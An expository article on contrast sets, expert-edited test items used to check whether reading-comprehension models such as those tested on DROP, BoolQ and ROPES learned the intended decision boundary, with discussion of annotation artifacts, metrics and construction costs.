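# Contrast sets: testing whether reading-comprehension models have learned the intended decision boundary

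## How reading comprehension is tested and why a high score can mislead

Reading comprehension, in natural language processing, is the task of answering questions about a passage of text. Researchers use it to measure how well a model understands what it reads, and since the mid-2010s they have relied mostly on large collections of questions from crowd workers, who are paid by the task over the internet. Because models could score high on these tests without having learned the skill behind them, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed adding contrast sets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. A contrast set is a small group of items that an expert makes by slightly editing one existing test item, usually so that the correct answer changes.

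### The usual test

A test item consists of a passage, a question and a gold label, which is the answer the test makers recorded as correct. The best-known collection of such items is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (*SQuAD*). Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers write its 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles and required every answer to be a span, a continuous stretch of words in the passage. One passage on the weather mentions water vapor that "falls under gravity". The question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the gold label is "gravity".

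The SQuAD team then randomly split the articles into a training set (80%), from which models learn, a development set (10%) for tuning, and a test set (10%). Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on test items that researchers set aside from the same collection as the training items. This guards against memorisation, since a model that had only stored its training questions could not answer new ones.

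Counting correct answers is easy when the answer is "yes" or "no". Spans need a rule for near misses, and SQuAD has two. Exact match gives a prediction 1 if it is identical to a gold answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the", and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Let P (precision) be the share of the predicted words that also occur in the gold answer, and R (recall) the share of the gold answer's words that occur in the prediction. Then

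F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose the gold answer is "movement of the monsoon trough" and a model predicts "monsoon trough". The exact match score is 0. Without the article, the gold answer has four words, and the prediction contains two of them and nothing else, so P = 1, R = 0.5 and F1 = 0.67. If a question has several gold answers, the best match counts, and the final score is the average over all questions. People also lose points this way. On the SQuAD test set they scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and Rajpurkar and colleagues attributed most of the mismatches to inessential phrases like the one in this example.

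According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), models' best F1 on SQuAD rose quickly, from 67.75 in August 2016 to above a human score of 91.22 (higher than the original paper's estimate) in September 2018. Models took ten months to surpass human performance on a second version, which added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not.

### Five datasets with narrower aims

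Most SQuAD questions require working out who did what to whom within a sentence or so. In 2019 several groups published datasets whose questions require something else, and five of these datasets appear repeatedly in the work on contrast sets.

*DROP* (Dua, Wang and colleagues, 2019) contains questions that require numerical reasoning, such as adding, counting or sorting figures from different parts of a paragraph. *Quoref* (Dasigi, Liu and colleagues, 2019) contains questions about people and things that the passage mentions under several names, so the reader has to work out what a pronoun or other mention refers to. In *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (ROPES; Lin, Tafjord and colleagues, 2019), the reader learns of a cause and its effect from a background passage and has to apply that relationship to a new situation. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) pairs each yes/no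 question, taken from a real Google search, with a Wikipedia paragraph that contains the answer. *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"* (Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues, 2019) introduces MC-TACO, which tests common sense about how long events last, how often they happen and in what order.

The scores at release left plenty of room:

| Dataset | Questions | Measure | Best model at release | People |
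|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 96,567 | F1 | 47.0 | 96.4 |
| Quoref | about 24,000 | F1 | 70.5 | 93.4 |
| ROPES | 14,322 | F1 | 61.6 | 89.0 |
| BoolQ | about 16,000 | accuracy | 80.4 | 90 |
| MC-TACO | 1,893 | exact match | 42.7 | 75.8 |

These figures are not comparable across rows, and some are less impressive than they look. About 62% of BoolQ answers are "yes", so a program that always says "yes" scores about 62. Most ROPES questions have two sensible answers, such as "more" and "less", and Lin and colleagues describe their best model as little better than guessing between the two. DROP uses SQuAD's F1 but sets it to 0 whenever the number in the prediction is wrong, because "12 yards" is not partly correct when the answer is "15 yards". Exact match has a different meaning in MC-TACO, where each question comes with a list of candidate answers, several of which may be plausible. The model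 earns the point only if it judges every candidate correctly.

Gold labels can be wrong. Three members of the BoolQ team relabelled 110 items and agreed with the gold label on 90% of them. Clark and colleagues judged six of the eleven disagreements debatable and the other five plain errors by the annotator. A model that scores 90% or more on such a test may be about as good as the test can measure.

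### Annotation artifacts and systematic gaps

A more serious problem is that a model can find the gold label without doing the task. The best-documented case is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset, which tests a skill closely related to reading comprehension. Each item has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, "contradiction" if it cannot be, and "neutral" if it might be. The premises are photo captions, and crowd workers wrote one hypothesis for each label per caption.

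The label describes a relation between two sentences, so in principle one of them alone should reveal little about it. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model that was given only one of the two, the hypothesis. It chose the right label for 69.0% of the SNLI test set, while always choosing the most common label scores 34.3%. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% with a much simpler classifier based only on which words and word pairs occur in the hypothesis.

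The clues come from the way people write when they have to produce many sentences fast. To contradict a caption about any activity, a worker can write that the person is sleeping. Poliak and colleagues found that 88% of the 108 occurrences of "sleeping" were in contradictions, as were all 52 occurrences of "Nobody". "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs show dogs. Entailed hypotheses tend to replace a specific word with a general one ("animal" for "dog"), and neutral ones tend to add a purpose. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of these habits to SNLI's instructions, whose examples the workers seem to have imitated. The sample premise was about two dogs running through a field. The sample entailed hypothesis had "animals outdoors", and the neutral one had puppies running "to catch a stick".

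An annotation artifact is a pattern that data collection leaves in a dataset and that predicts the answer without the skill under test. In SNLI, for example, the word "nobody" signals contradiction only because of how people wrote the examples. A model can also succeed with half the input by using knowledge about the world, which is not an artifact. In another of the ten datasets that Poliak and colleagues examined, their model correctly accepted that experts were sentient and rejected the claim that a campaign was, without using the premise.

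Gururangan and colleagues tested how much the scores of the leading models of the time depended on artifacts. They divided the SNLI test set into items that their hypothesis-only classifier got right (easy) and items that it got wrong (hard), and ran three strong models, each with access to both sentences, on the two parts. The models scored 84.7% to 86.5% overall, 92.4% to 93.4% on the easy part, and 69.4% to 72.7% on the hard part. The hard items may be harder for other reasons too, so artifacts may not account for the whole difference. An accuracy of 70% is still about twice what guessing would give, so the models had learned something about inference, but less than their overall scores suggested.

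An artifact usually arises because some kind of example is missing from the data. Gardner and colleagues point out that "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in SNLI's entailment examples, and that this has nothing to do with entailment. A caption about a man asleep on a bench would entail the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", but the workers rarely wrote such items. This omission is a systematic gap, a kind of input that the collection process leaves out of both training and test data. A model's predictions on such inputs therefore don't affect its score.

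Reading datasets have artifacts and gaps. In DROP, 2 is the most common answer to questions that begin "How many", and when a question asks which of two events came first, the events tend to have happened in the order the passage gives them. In Quoref, the passage is often about one main character. Dasigi and colleagues tested a model built on Google's language model BERT and found that the answer was the first or most frequent entity in the passage for 51% of the questions the model got right, but only 12% of those it got wrong. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later reported that the best Quoref models scored considerably lower on a new sample with fewer such biases.

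Researchers commonly look for artifacts by withholding part of the input, as with SNLI. *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (Kaushik and Lipton, 2018) applied this check to five reading benchmarks. On 14 of the 20 tasks in one of them, bAbI, a model that never saw the question was right more than half the time, though SQuAD came out better. DROP passes the check easily, with an F1 of 8.6 for a model given only the question and 2.3 for one given only the passage. But the check can miss shortcuts that require both the passage and the question, such as exploiting the order of events in DROP.

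### Why a random split does not help

A random split puts much the same artifacts in the training and test sets, so held-out accuracy is very unlikely to expose them. Suppose 88% of the items containing "sleeping" in a collection are contradictions. If a random tenth of the collection is held out for testing, the share will be close to 88% in both parts. A model that learns the rule "sleeping means contradiction" from the training part will then be right on about 88% of those test items. Gaps in the data also appear in both parts. If workers almost never wrote an entailed hypothesis containing "sleeping", neither part will have more than a handful, and hardly any test items can count against the rule.

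Collecting more data in the same way does not help here, as *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows. Keeping all questions about one passage on the same side of the train-test split, as DROP does, does not help much either. It prevents a model from benefiting from a passage it has already seen, but the same people, following the same instructions, wrote the questions on both sides.

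ROPES offers some direct evidence of this. Lin and colleagues first split their data by situation, and models scored high. They suspected that the habits of a few prolific workers explained the scores, so they split the data again by author, with seven people's questions for training, two people's for development and two people's for the test. Models then had difficulty with the new writers' questions. Without the background passage, which should be indispensable, the larger of their two main models fell from 70.2 to 55.2 F1 on the development set but only from 61.1 to 60.4 on the test set. The test score was near guessing to begin with, so the model probably could make little use of the background when the questions came from unfamiliar people. The test set had only two writers, and two others might have given different results.

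Replacing the crowd workers with a language model does not remove the problem either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) describes hypothesis-only classifiers that were trained on SNLI and tested on items written by GPT-4. The BERT-based classifier scored 88% on these items, compared with 72% on SNLI's own evaluation items. GPT-4 apparently writes contradictions in much the same way as hurried people, but more predictably.

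### Minimal pairs

A test therefore needs items that differ only in the thing being tested, an idea much older than machine reading. Phonologists call two words a minimal pair if they differ in one sound and in meaning. "Sip" and "zip", for example, show that English treats "s" and "z" as distinct sounds, and by the 1940s such pairs were a standard tool for working out the sound system of an unfamiliar language. Hector Levesque applied the principle to artificial intelligence in 2011 with the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of twin sentences in which a small change alters what a pronoun refers to. If the trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big, "it" is the trophy; if "big" becomes "small", "it" is the suitcase. Word associations should help little here, since the twins share nearly all their words, and the hypothesis-only model of Poliak and colleagues did no better than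 chance on a dataset of similar pronoun sentences. However, the first system to beat chance on the original examples scored 57.1% in 2018, and a fine-tuned model reached 90.1% a year later, according to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), which attributes this to weaknesses that a system can exploit without human-level intelligence. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) recounts the challenge's history. Minimal pairs had also reached reading comprehension by then. The instructions for ROPES encouraged workers to write their questions in such pairs, for instance by changing "more" to "less" so that the right answer switches from one flower to the other. The ROPES pairs were part of the original collection and appear in both the training and test data, whereas contrast sets apply the same kind of change afterwards, and only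 to test items.

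## What a contrast set is

To specify which edited items belong in a contrast set, Gardner and colleagues first define a decision boundary, then the part of it near one test item, and finally the contrast set as a sample from that part.

### The definitions

People usually picture a decision boundary as a line or surface that separates inputs with different answers. Text has no room for such a surface, because there is no continuous range of sentences between one sentence and another. Gardner and colleagues therefore define a decision boundary as a partition, the division of all possible inputs by answer. If x is an input and y its answer, the partition is the set of all pairs

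{(x, y)}.

In reading comprehension, x is a passage with a question, and y is the correct answer. Where surfaces exist, the two definitions are equivalent, because the surfaces and the partition can each be worked out from the other. The answers a model would give form another partition, and the purpose of a test is to find where it differs from the correct one.

Nobody can compare the two everywhere, so Gardner and colleagues look only at the neighbourhood of a single test item x, which they call the pivot. Let d(x, x') be the distance between two inputs, and let ε (epsilon) be a small positive number. The local decision boundary around x is the set

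{(x', y') : d(x, x') < ε},

that is, every input closer to the pivot than ε, together with its correct answer. Despite the name, this set is not a border. It contains the pivot, whose distance from itself is 0, and it may contain many neighbours with the same answer as the pivot. If ε is very small, all of them may have that answer.

A contrast set C(x) is any sample of points from the local decision boundary. The experts typically choose points whose label y' differs from the original label y, but the definition does not require it. For example, in a task about the order of events, one of the paper's edits swaps two clauses of a sentence about an astronaut without changing which event came first. The sample can be as small as one edited item, as in the ROPES sets. BoolQ has 339 edited questions in 70 sets, or almost five per set. A model is consistent on a set only if it gets every item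 right, and even then it may be wrong about nearby points outside the sample.

### The two-dimensional picture

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the idea with points on a plane, each with one of two labels. When the points cover the whole plane, only a complicated curve can separate the labels. They then empty some regions to represent systematic gaps in the data, and a simple line is enough to separate the remaining points. The test points come from a random split of the same data, so they have the same gaps and the simple line scores well on them. The researchers then add new points in a small ball around one test point. The correct curve runs through this ball, and the simple line puts some of the new points on the wrong side. Filling every gap would be impossible, but researchers can repeat this step around many test points.

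For DROP's questions about which of two events came first, one dimension of the picture could be the order in which the events appear in the passage, and the other the order of their dates. The two orders tend to agree in the original data, so the region where they disagree is nearly empty, and choosing the event that appears first works almost as well as comparing the dates. If an expert swaps the dates in a test passage, the item moves into that region, where only comparing the dates gives the right answer.

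This works because the edit is small. Gardner and colleagues want the edited item to keep whatever artifacts the pivot had, so that a misleading clue still points to the old answer after the gold label has changed. A complete rewrite might remove the clue, and a model that depends on it could then answer correctly by luck.

This two-dimensional picture is a big simplification, since nobody has an agreed list of the dimensions of language. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to edit a text "locally" and that even experts will not think of every gap. Because the pivots come from the original test set, contrast sets can fill the parts of a gap that lie close to existing test items, but they will still lack kinds of questions that are far from all of those items.

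### Who decides what is close

The definitions don't specify a formula for d, a value for ε or a sampling method. These choices are left to experts on the dataset, who write an x' that is similar to x but differs in a way that matters. Gardner and colleagues consider this sufficient for a start and suggest that others could work out a formal treatment. Without one, two experts may disagree about whether an edited item is close enough to its pivot, and they can't use the definition to settle it.

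Other researchers have set numerical limits on the edits. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Contrast Consistency of Open-Domain Question Answering Systems on Minimally Edited Questions*, worked with questions that come without a passage. They kept an edited question only if it differed from the original by one to three words and had a different answer. They also required a similarity of at least 0.95, where the maximum is 1, between the lists of numbers that a language model computes to represent the two questions. In one of their pairs, one question is who wrote the music for the national anthem and the other is who wrote the lyrics. Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, told crowd workers editing BoolQ questions to add or remove at most four terms. Limits on the number of words are easy to check, but they are a poor measure of how much the meaning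 changes, since adding the single word "not" can reverse it.

A better distance would not remove the need for judgement. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, call a distance aligned with the correct labels if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that doesn't. With such a distance and one example of each label, a program could label any new input correctly by copying the label of the nearest example, so constructing the distance is as hard as solving the task.

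An aligned distance would also be useless for contrast sets. Any ball around the pivot large enough to contain an item with a different answer would have to contain every item with the pivot's answer, however little it resembled the pivot. Contrast sets need a distance that is not aligned, such as one based on wording, so that items with different answers can be close together.

The choice of sample also matters, even when people agree on the distance. Most test items have many close neighbours with a different answer, some of them much harder than others. An expert who looks for subtle changes will produce a harder test than one who replaces each key word with its opposite, though both follow the definition.

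### Three edited BoolQ questions

Gardner and colleagues give three examples of their BoolQ edits. The last column shows how many word insertions, deletions or replacements it takes to turn the old question into the new one.

| Original question | Answer | Edited question | Answer | Word changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Deion Sanders ever win a world series? | no | Did Deion Sanders ever play in a world series? | yes | 2 |
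| Does the president live in the White House? | yes | Did George Washington live in the White House? | no | 3 |
| Is "Fate and the Furious" the last movie? | no | Is "Fate and the Furious" the first of multiple movies? | yes | 4 |

The Sanders edit is small, and the new answer follows from the passage's statement that Sanders "participated in the 1992 World Series with the Braves". The original answer is less secure because the printed passage doesn't include the result of that series, so the reader has to know it or assume that the passage would have mentioned a win. Clark and colleagues found this kind of inference, which they call "missing mention", in 6.6% of the BoolQ questions they examined. The edited question requires little more than recognising that "participated in" means "played in". The edit therefore changes the kind of reasoning as well as the answer, and a model that gets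 only one of the two questions right has not necessarily confused winning with playing.

Rewriting the White House question to ask about George Washington takes three word changes, but the meaning changes more, from a present-day office to one man in the eighteenth century. According to the passage, the building has been the home of every president since John Adams in 1800. The answer "no" follows if the reader also knows that Washington was president before Adams. Clark and colleagues classed 8.5% of their BoolQ sample as requiring outside knowledge like this to connect the passage to the question. However, a model that knows some American history could answer the Washington question without reading the passage.

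The film edit is the largest of the three, one word over the limit that Zhang and colleagues set, and its new answer, "yes", seems to be wrong. In the passage, a ninth and a tenth film are scheduled for 2020 and 2021, so *The Fate of the Furious* (the film's actual title) is not the last. It is also unlikely to be the first if the ninth is still to come, and it is in fact the eighth. "Yes" is defensible only if the question means the first of the films listed in the passage, which is not how most people would read it. A model that understood the passage would probably answer "no" and be marked wrong.

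One person wrote the BoolQ edits and another verified them, but this item still got through. Khashabi and colleagues checked more strictly. Three workers answered each edited question and could also choose "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". They dropped any question without a consistent majority for "yes" or "no". One doubtful label among three examples is a reason to check contrast sets as carefully as any other test data, though we can't use it to estimate the error rate in all 339.

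### What "the true boundary" means for BoolQ

A contrast set is supposed to show whether a model's decision boundary matches the true one near the pivot. DROP's makers can say what the true boundary depends on, because they designed the questions to require numerical reasoning. BoolQ's questions, however, are Google searches by people who weren't writing a test, and Gardner and colleagues concede that the dataset has no clear set of "intended phenomena". Clark and colleagues sorted the questions by type of reasoning only after collecting them, and found that recognising a paraphrase was enough for 38.7%, while the rest needed a variety of other inferences. Gardner and colleagues label their three examples by the part of the question they edited (adjective change, event change and entity change), not by skill.

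In BoolQ, then, the true boundary can only be the line between questions that a careful reader of the passage would answer "yes" and those they would answer "no". This standard is workable, and the Sanders edit meets it. It also means that a failure on a BoolQ contrast set shows only that the model did not follow a change in the correct answer, not which skill it lacks.

The correct answer is not always clear. Some of BoolQ's original labels are debatable, and such cases are probably more common among edited questions, which lie close to the point where the answer changes. An edit can also produce a question that the passage does not answer. Tramèr and colleagues define a separate category for inputs that people cannot label, but Gardner and colleagues' partition assigns every input an answer. BoolQ's annotators could reject unclear or unanswerable questions, so its test set has only "yes"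 and "no" answers, and whoever edits a question has to make sure that one of the two still applies.

It is also somewhat unclear which questions belong to the task. The people who typed the original questions did not know the answers, whereas the expert who edits a question has just read the passage. Clark and colleagues noticed that questions like "Was Obama born in 1962?" are rare in BoolQ, probably because people prefer to ask when he was born. An edited question can have a correct label even if hardly anyone would type it into a search engine. Gardner and colleagues want contrast sets to test a dataset's original intent more thoroughly, not to add new challenges, but BoolQ has no list of skills that an expert could use to judge where that intent ends.

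### How contrast sets differ from other tests

Gardner and colleagues call contrast sets and adversarial examples almost methodological opposites. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the model's answer changes although the gold label does not. On a failed contrast item, the gold label has changed but the model's answer typically has not. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), an early paper on this opposite error in image models, calls inputs that cause it "invariance-based" adversarial examples and defines them as the complement of the usual kind. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing 20 pixels, and models that were too insensitive to small changes still classified it as a 3. They also found that training image models to resist ordinary adversarial examples made this error more frequent. One model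 had a proven accuracy of 87% under changes up to a certain size, assuming that such changes never alter the digit. On images that the researchers had altered by hand within that limit, it agreed with human judges only 12% of the time.

In reading comprehension, the distinction between adversarial examples and contrast sets is less clear. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) added a distracting sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. One question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the answer is John Elway. When the added sentence mentioned a Jeff Dean who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a model answered "Jeff Dean". This is an adversarial example because the model's answer changed while the gold label stayed the same. But Jia and Liang attribute the error to the model not noticing that changing a few words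 can change what a sentence states, which a contrast set is also meant to detect.

Adversarial examples don't always require access to a model. In one version of their experiment, Jia and Liang chose the extra sentence at random from those that human checkers had approved. The average F1 of their four main models still fell from about 76 to about 43, while human F1 fell only from 92.6 to 89.2. Conversely, Khashabi and colleagues used a model to steer their workers towards difficult questions, although most of those edits were meant to change the gold label. Changing the label and consulting a model are therefore separate choices. For contrast sets, Gardner and colleagues usually change the label, and they don't consult a model, so that the items don't reflect one model's peculiarities.

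A paraphrase test uses only label-preserving edits. In *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing*, Gan and Ng (2019) made two sets of reworded SQuAD questions, and several leading models scored significantly lower on both. In *DuReader_robust* (2020), a Chinese reading-comprehension dataset, rewording the question changed the baseline models' predictions in 16% to 22% of cases, and more often when more words changed.

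A test needs both edits that preserve the label and edits that change it. A program that always answers "yes" passes every paraphrase test for consistency, but it fails any contrast set that includes a question whose answer is "no". A program that answers the pivot correctly and reverses its answer after any edit gets a perfect score on a yes/no contrast set in which every edit changes the label, but it gets any paraphrase of the pivot wrong.

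Some test methods combine the two. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a collection of methods for testing language models by their behaviour. Its invariance tests make changes that should not affect the prediction, such as replacing one place name with another when the task is to judge whether a tweet is positive. Its directional tests make changes with a predictable effect, such as adding "You are lame." to a tweet, which should not make the prediction more positive. *SCORE* (2026) describes a similar pair of checks for systems that answer questions about hazards. The answer should stay much the same after a paraphrase and change when the question is about a different hazard or place. These checks compare a model's answers with each other and need no gold label. A contrast set is more demanding because it also requires the new answer to be correct.

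CheckList also includes small challenge sets, which researchers write from scratch to test one ability. Ribeiro and colleagues generated many sentences like "I didn't love the food" from a template, and a commercial model misjudged 76.4% of them. Writing from scratch is useful for testing things that a dataset rarely contains. But when a model fails, it can be hard to tell whether it lacks the ability or the style of the sentences is unfamiliar. A contrast set makes the second explanation less likely, because each edited item shares most of its words with a pivot from the dataset's test set. Challenge sets can also contain minimal pairs, as the Winograd sentences do. Gardner and colleagues describe their contribution as grouping the edits around existing test items and scoring each group as a whole.

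Finally, researchers can collect a new test set by repeating the original procedure, usually to check for adaptive overfitting. This happens when people choose models by their scores on the same test items for years, so that scores rise without a matching improvement on new items. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) had crowd workers write 7,938 new questions on 48 other Wikipedia articles, with the same instructions and nearly the same process as for SQuAD. The team then tested more than 100 models on these questions. The F1 scores differed from the original ones by only 1.5 points on average, so overfitting to the old test items could not explain the high scores.

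Annotation artifacts could still affect the scores, since the new questions came from the same procedure. Miller and colleagues also repeated the procedure with other kinds of passages, and average F1 fell by 3.8 points on *New York Times* articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews. These out-of-domain tests measure how well a model performs on a different source of text, but their questions still reflect the habits of question writers. A contrast set keeps the source and changes the details that determine the answer.

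## How contrast sets are built, by hand and by machine

The definition leaves the choice of edits to whoever builds the contrast set. Gardner and colleagues recommend that a dataset's creators write its contrast sets by hand. They built contrast sets by hand for ten existing datasets, and in most cases the original creators made the edits. Other researchers have since used crowd workers, grammar rules and language models for some or all of the work, mainly to save time.

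### The hand procedure

The work begins with a list of the skills that the dataset should test. For syntactic parsing, in which a program works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, one entry could be the attachment of prepositional phrases. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the phrase "with forks" describes the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs", "with meatballs" describes the spaghetti. The list keeps the edits focused on what the dataset is meant to test. The dataset's makers are the preferred editors mainly because they should already have thought hard about these skills. Gardner and colleagues also doubt that crowd workers could easily learn which inputs belong to a task.

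The editors then draw pivots from the ordinary test set, so that every edited item stays close to the kind of text the model was trained on. Gardner and colleagues advise against training models on similar contrast sets. The same editors would have written the training and test sets, and a model could learn their habits, just as models learned the habits of the SNLI workers.

Editors do not look at a model's answers while they work, since this would bias the test towards that model's weaknesses. The DROP team, by contrast, accepted only questions that an earlier model, BiDAF, could not answer. Gardner and colleagues do let editors try a handful of early edits on a model to see which skills are worth their time, provided they keep this separate from the real editing.

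For a similar reason, they would like contrast sets to be released with the dataset, before anyone knows what models get wrong. The makers can then state in advance what result would satisfy them, and other researchers don't spend years drawing conclusions from inflated scores. The first ten contrast sets came too late for this because their datasets were already in use.

Editors should also record the type of each edit so that they can later break down the scores by type. For MATRES, a dataset about the order of events in news articles, the editors noted whether an edit changed the order of mention, the tense of a verb or a conjunction such as "before". For DROP, they sorted only 100 of the 947 edited items, and the published file omits the edit types. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) wanted to compare the DROP edits with machine-written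 ones. Because the types were missing, one of them had to sort the items by hand, found only about 20 in which the passage's events had changed order, and could not reliably identify the questions with a reversed meaning.

Finally, a second person should check the answer, because the editor knows which answer the edit should produce and can easily overlook a mistake. The checks varied across datasets. One person negated each claim in PERSPECTRUM, a dataset of arguments for and against claims, and two others separately judged the new labels. BoolQ had one editor and one checker, while a single annotator wrote all 150 parsing items. For most of the other datasets, Gardner and colleagues report the combined hours for writing and validation but do not describe the validation.

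### Three kinds of edit in DROP

DROP's passages are mostly about American football games, census results and wars. The football questions require combining several numbers or facts far more often than the others do. A typical one asks for the difference in length, in yards, between a team's first and last touchdowns. The editors used common patterns like this from the training data to add reasoning steps to other questions.

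They also reversed the meaning of parts of a question, changing "shortest" to "longest" and "later" to "earlier". They changed "How many countries" to "Which countries", so that the answer is a list of names and guessing 2 no longer helps.

The third kind of edit applies to questions about which of two events came first, mainly in the passages about wars. The editors changed the order in which the question names the events, the order in which the passage mentions them, or their dates. In one passage, Spain regains Bahia and Breda in the spring of 1625 and repulses the English at Cadiz that autumn. After the edit, the fighting at Cadiz takes place in the winter of the year before. The passage still mentions it last, so a model that picks whichever event is mentioned first will now be wrong. The other two changes do not necessarily affect the answer. For example, asking whether B or A happened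 first has the same answer as asking whether A or B did.

Gardner and colleagues sorted 100 edited items by type of change, and found that 38 had an added step, 37 had a reversed meaning and 25 had reordered events. The whole collection has 947 edited items in 623 sets, or about 1.5 per pivot. Three annotators wrote and validated it in roughly 16 hours.

### Quoref, ROPES and MC-TACO

The edits to Quoref make it harder to find the person or thing that the question is about. The editors inserted sentences between a name and a later reference to it, or replaced the name with a less common one. They also extended questions. "Who hides their identity" became a question about that person's nationality, and a question about someone's name became a question about the name of that person's father. Inserting a sentence doesn't change the correct answer, so these sets mix label-preserving and label-changing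 edits.

ROPES has more places to edit, because each item has a background passage, a situation and a question. In one background passage, the editors changed the effect of gibberellins, a group of plant hormones, from making a plant grow to making it "stop growing". The new background is false in the real world, so the item also tests whether a model relies on the text or on prior knowledge. Other edits moved a cause from one thing in the situation to another, for example by changing which kind of tree frog lives in which habitat. Some edits made the situation more complicated. In one original, Sue puts two sugar cubes into her tea and Ann adds the same amount of granulated sugar. In the edited version, they first exchange their sugar, so the reader has to track who ends up with which kind.

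In MC-TACO, the editors tried to keep the question and the common sense behind it while changing the circumstances. One item is about how often a man called Tom drinks. "Every other night" is a likely answer when the original sentence describes him as "a dissolute alcoholic", but an unlikely one after the editors give him very healthy habits. They adjusted the candidate answers where necessary so that each question still had both plausible and implausible ones.

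The table shows how long each collection took. The hours are approximate totals for all annotators, and the last column gives the hours per edited item.

| Dataset | Edited items | Sets | Annotators | Hours | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 947 | 623 | 3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Quoref | 700 | 415 | 4 | 35 | 3.0 |
| ROPES | 974 | 974 | 2 | 65 | 4.0 |
| BoolQ | 339 | 70 | 2 | 16 | 2.8 |
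| MC-TACO | 646 | 646 | 2 | 12 | 1.1 |

Gardner and colleagues estimated that the work usually took one to three minutes per item, or 17 to 50 hours for a thousand items. ROPES took somewhat longer, probably because its editors often had to rewrite a situation instead of a single word. Parsing took the longest, at 10 to 15 minutes per item. Few sentences allowed the right kind of edit, and the annotator had to redo part of the grammatical analysis each time. Even the slowest of the five reading collections took about two working weeks, which is little compared with the effort of collecting a dataset in the first place.

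### Whether an added step tests the same boundary

Contrast sets are not supposed to add new challenges, but Gardner and colleagues added reasoning steps to DROP, Quoref and ROPES. Their DROP edits can be defended as filling a gap in the dataset. DROP already tested whether models could combine facts, and the edits only extended reasoning patterns from its training questions to passages about wars and censuses.

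But a failure is harder to interpret when the edit adds a step. Questions about the shortest and the longest touchdown require the same skill and much the same facts, so a model that gets only the first right has probably used a shortcut. A question with an added step requires something the original didn't, so a model may answer the original without a shortcut and still fail the new question because it can't do the subtraction or find the person's nationality. In DROP, these edits at least did not exaggerate the model's weakness, since it scored better on them than on the other two kinds.

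Removing a step avoids the ambiguity. In *Break, Perturb, Build*, Geva, Wolfson and Berant (2021) used a program to shorten questions this way. For instance, one DROP question asked for the adult population of a place excluding seniors, and the program removed the exclusion. TASE, a strong DROP model at the time, scored almost 50 F1 points lower on the shortened questions than on the originals. Human checkers accepted only 82% of the shortened DROP questions, but the faulty ones were too few to explain the gap. TASE apparently got many full questions right without being able to answer the simpler ones inside them. UnifiedQA, a model trained on many question-answering datasets, did at least as well on the shortened questions as on the originals, though its DROP scores were low on both.

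Adding a reasoning step therefore tests the skills DROP is meant to test, but provides only weak evidence about the decision boundary around the pivot. Reporting results for these edits separately would solve most of this problem, which is another reason to record the type of each edit from the start.

### Experts and crowd workers on the same reviews

Two groups edited the same IMDb film reviews, which allows a partial test of the advice to use experts. The task in this dataset is to tell positive reviews from negative ones. For *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to reverse the verdict of each review while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each review, and each was paid $0.65 for an edit that took about five minutes.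 The researchers read every result over four weeks, rejected about 2%, and chose one acceptable version per review at random. Gardner and colleagues then had three experts edit the same 488 test reviews and 100 others, which took about 70 hours, or seven minutes per review.

Both groups tested BERT, and the comparison depends on whether they trained it in the same way. Kaushik and colleagues give results for three amounts of original training data:

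| Training reviews | Original test reviews | Crowd-edited reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 3,400 | 90.2% | 86.1% |
| 19,000 | 93.2% | 88.3% |

Gardner and colleagues write that they used the same set-up and training data, but they don't say which of these versions they used. Their model scored 93.8% on the original reviews, which fits only the last row. The 0.6-point difference from that row is about three of the 488 reviews, as one would expect if they retrained the model. Their model scored 84.2% on the expert edits, so accuracy fell by 9.6 points on the expert edits and by 4.9 points on the crowd edits.

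The expert edits seem to be harder, but the two scores on edited reviews differ by only about 20 reviews, which is just within the range that chance could produce. The scores also don't show why they differ. Some crowd edits made the new verdict obvious, such as one that changed "3 stars out of 10" to 8 stars. Others were subtle, such as putting quotation marks around "deep" and "realistic" to make praise sarcastic. One of the experts' edits changed "extremely tolerant" to "extremely amused" and "quite sick" to "quite happy", and left in place a remark about the film's bad review in the paper.

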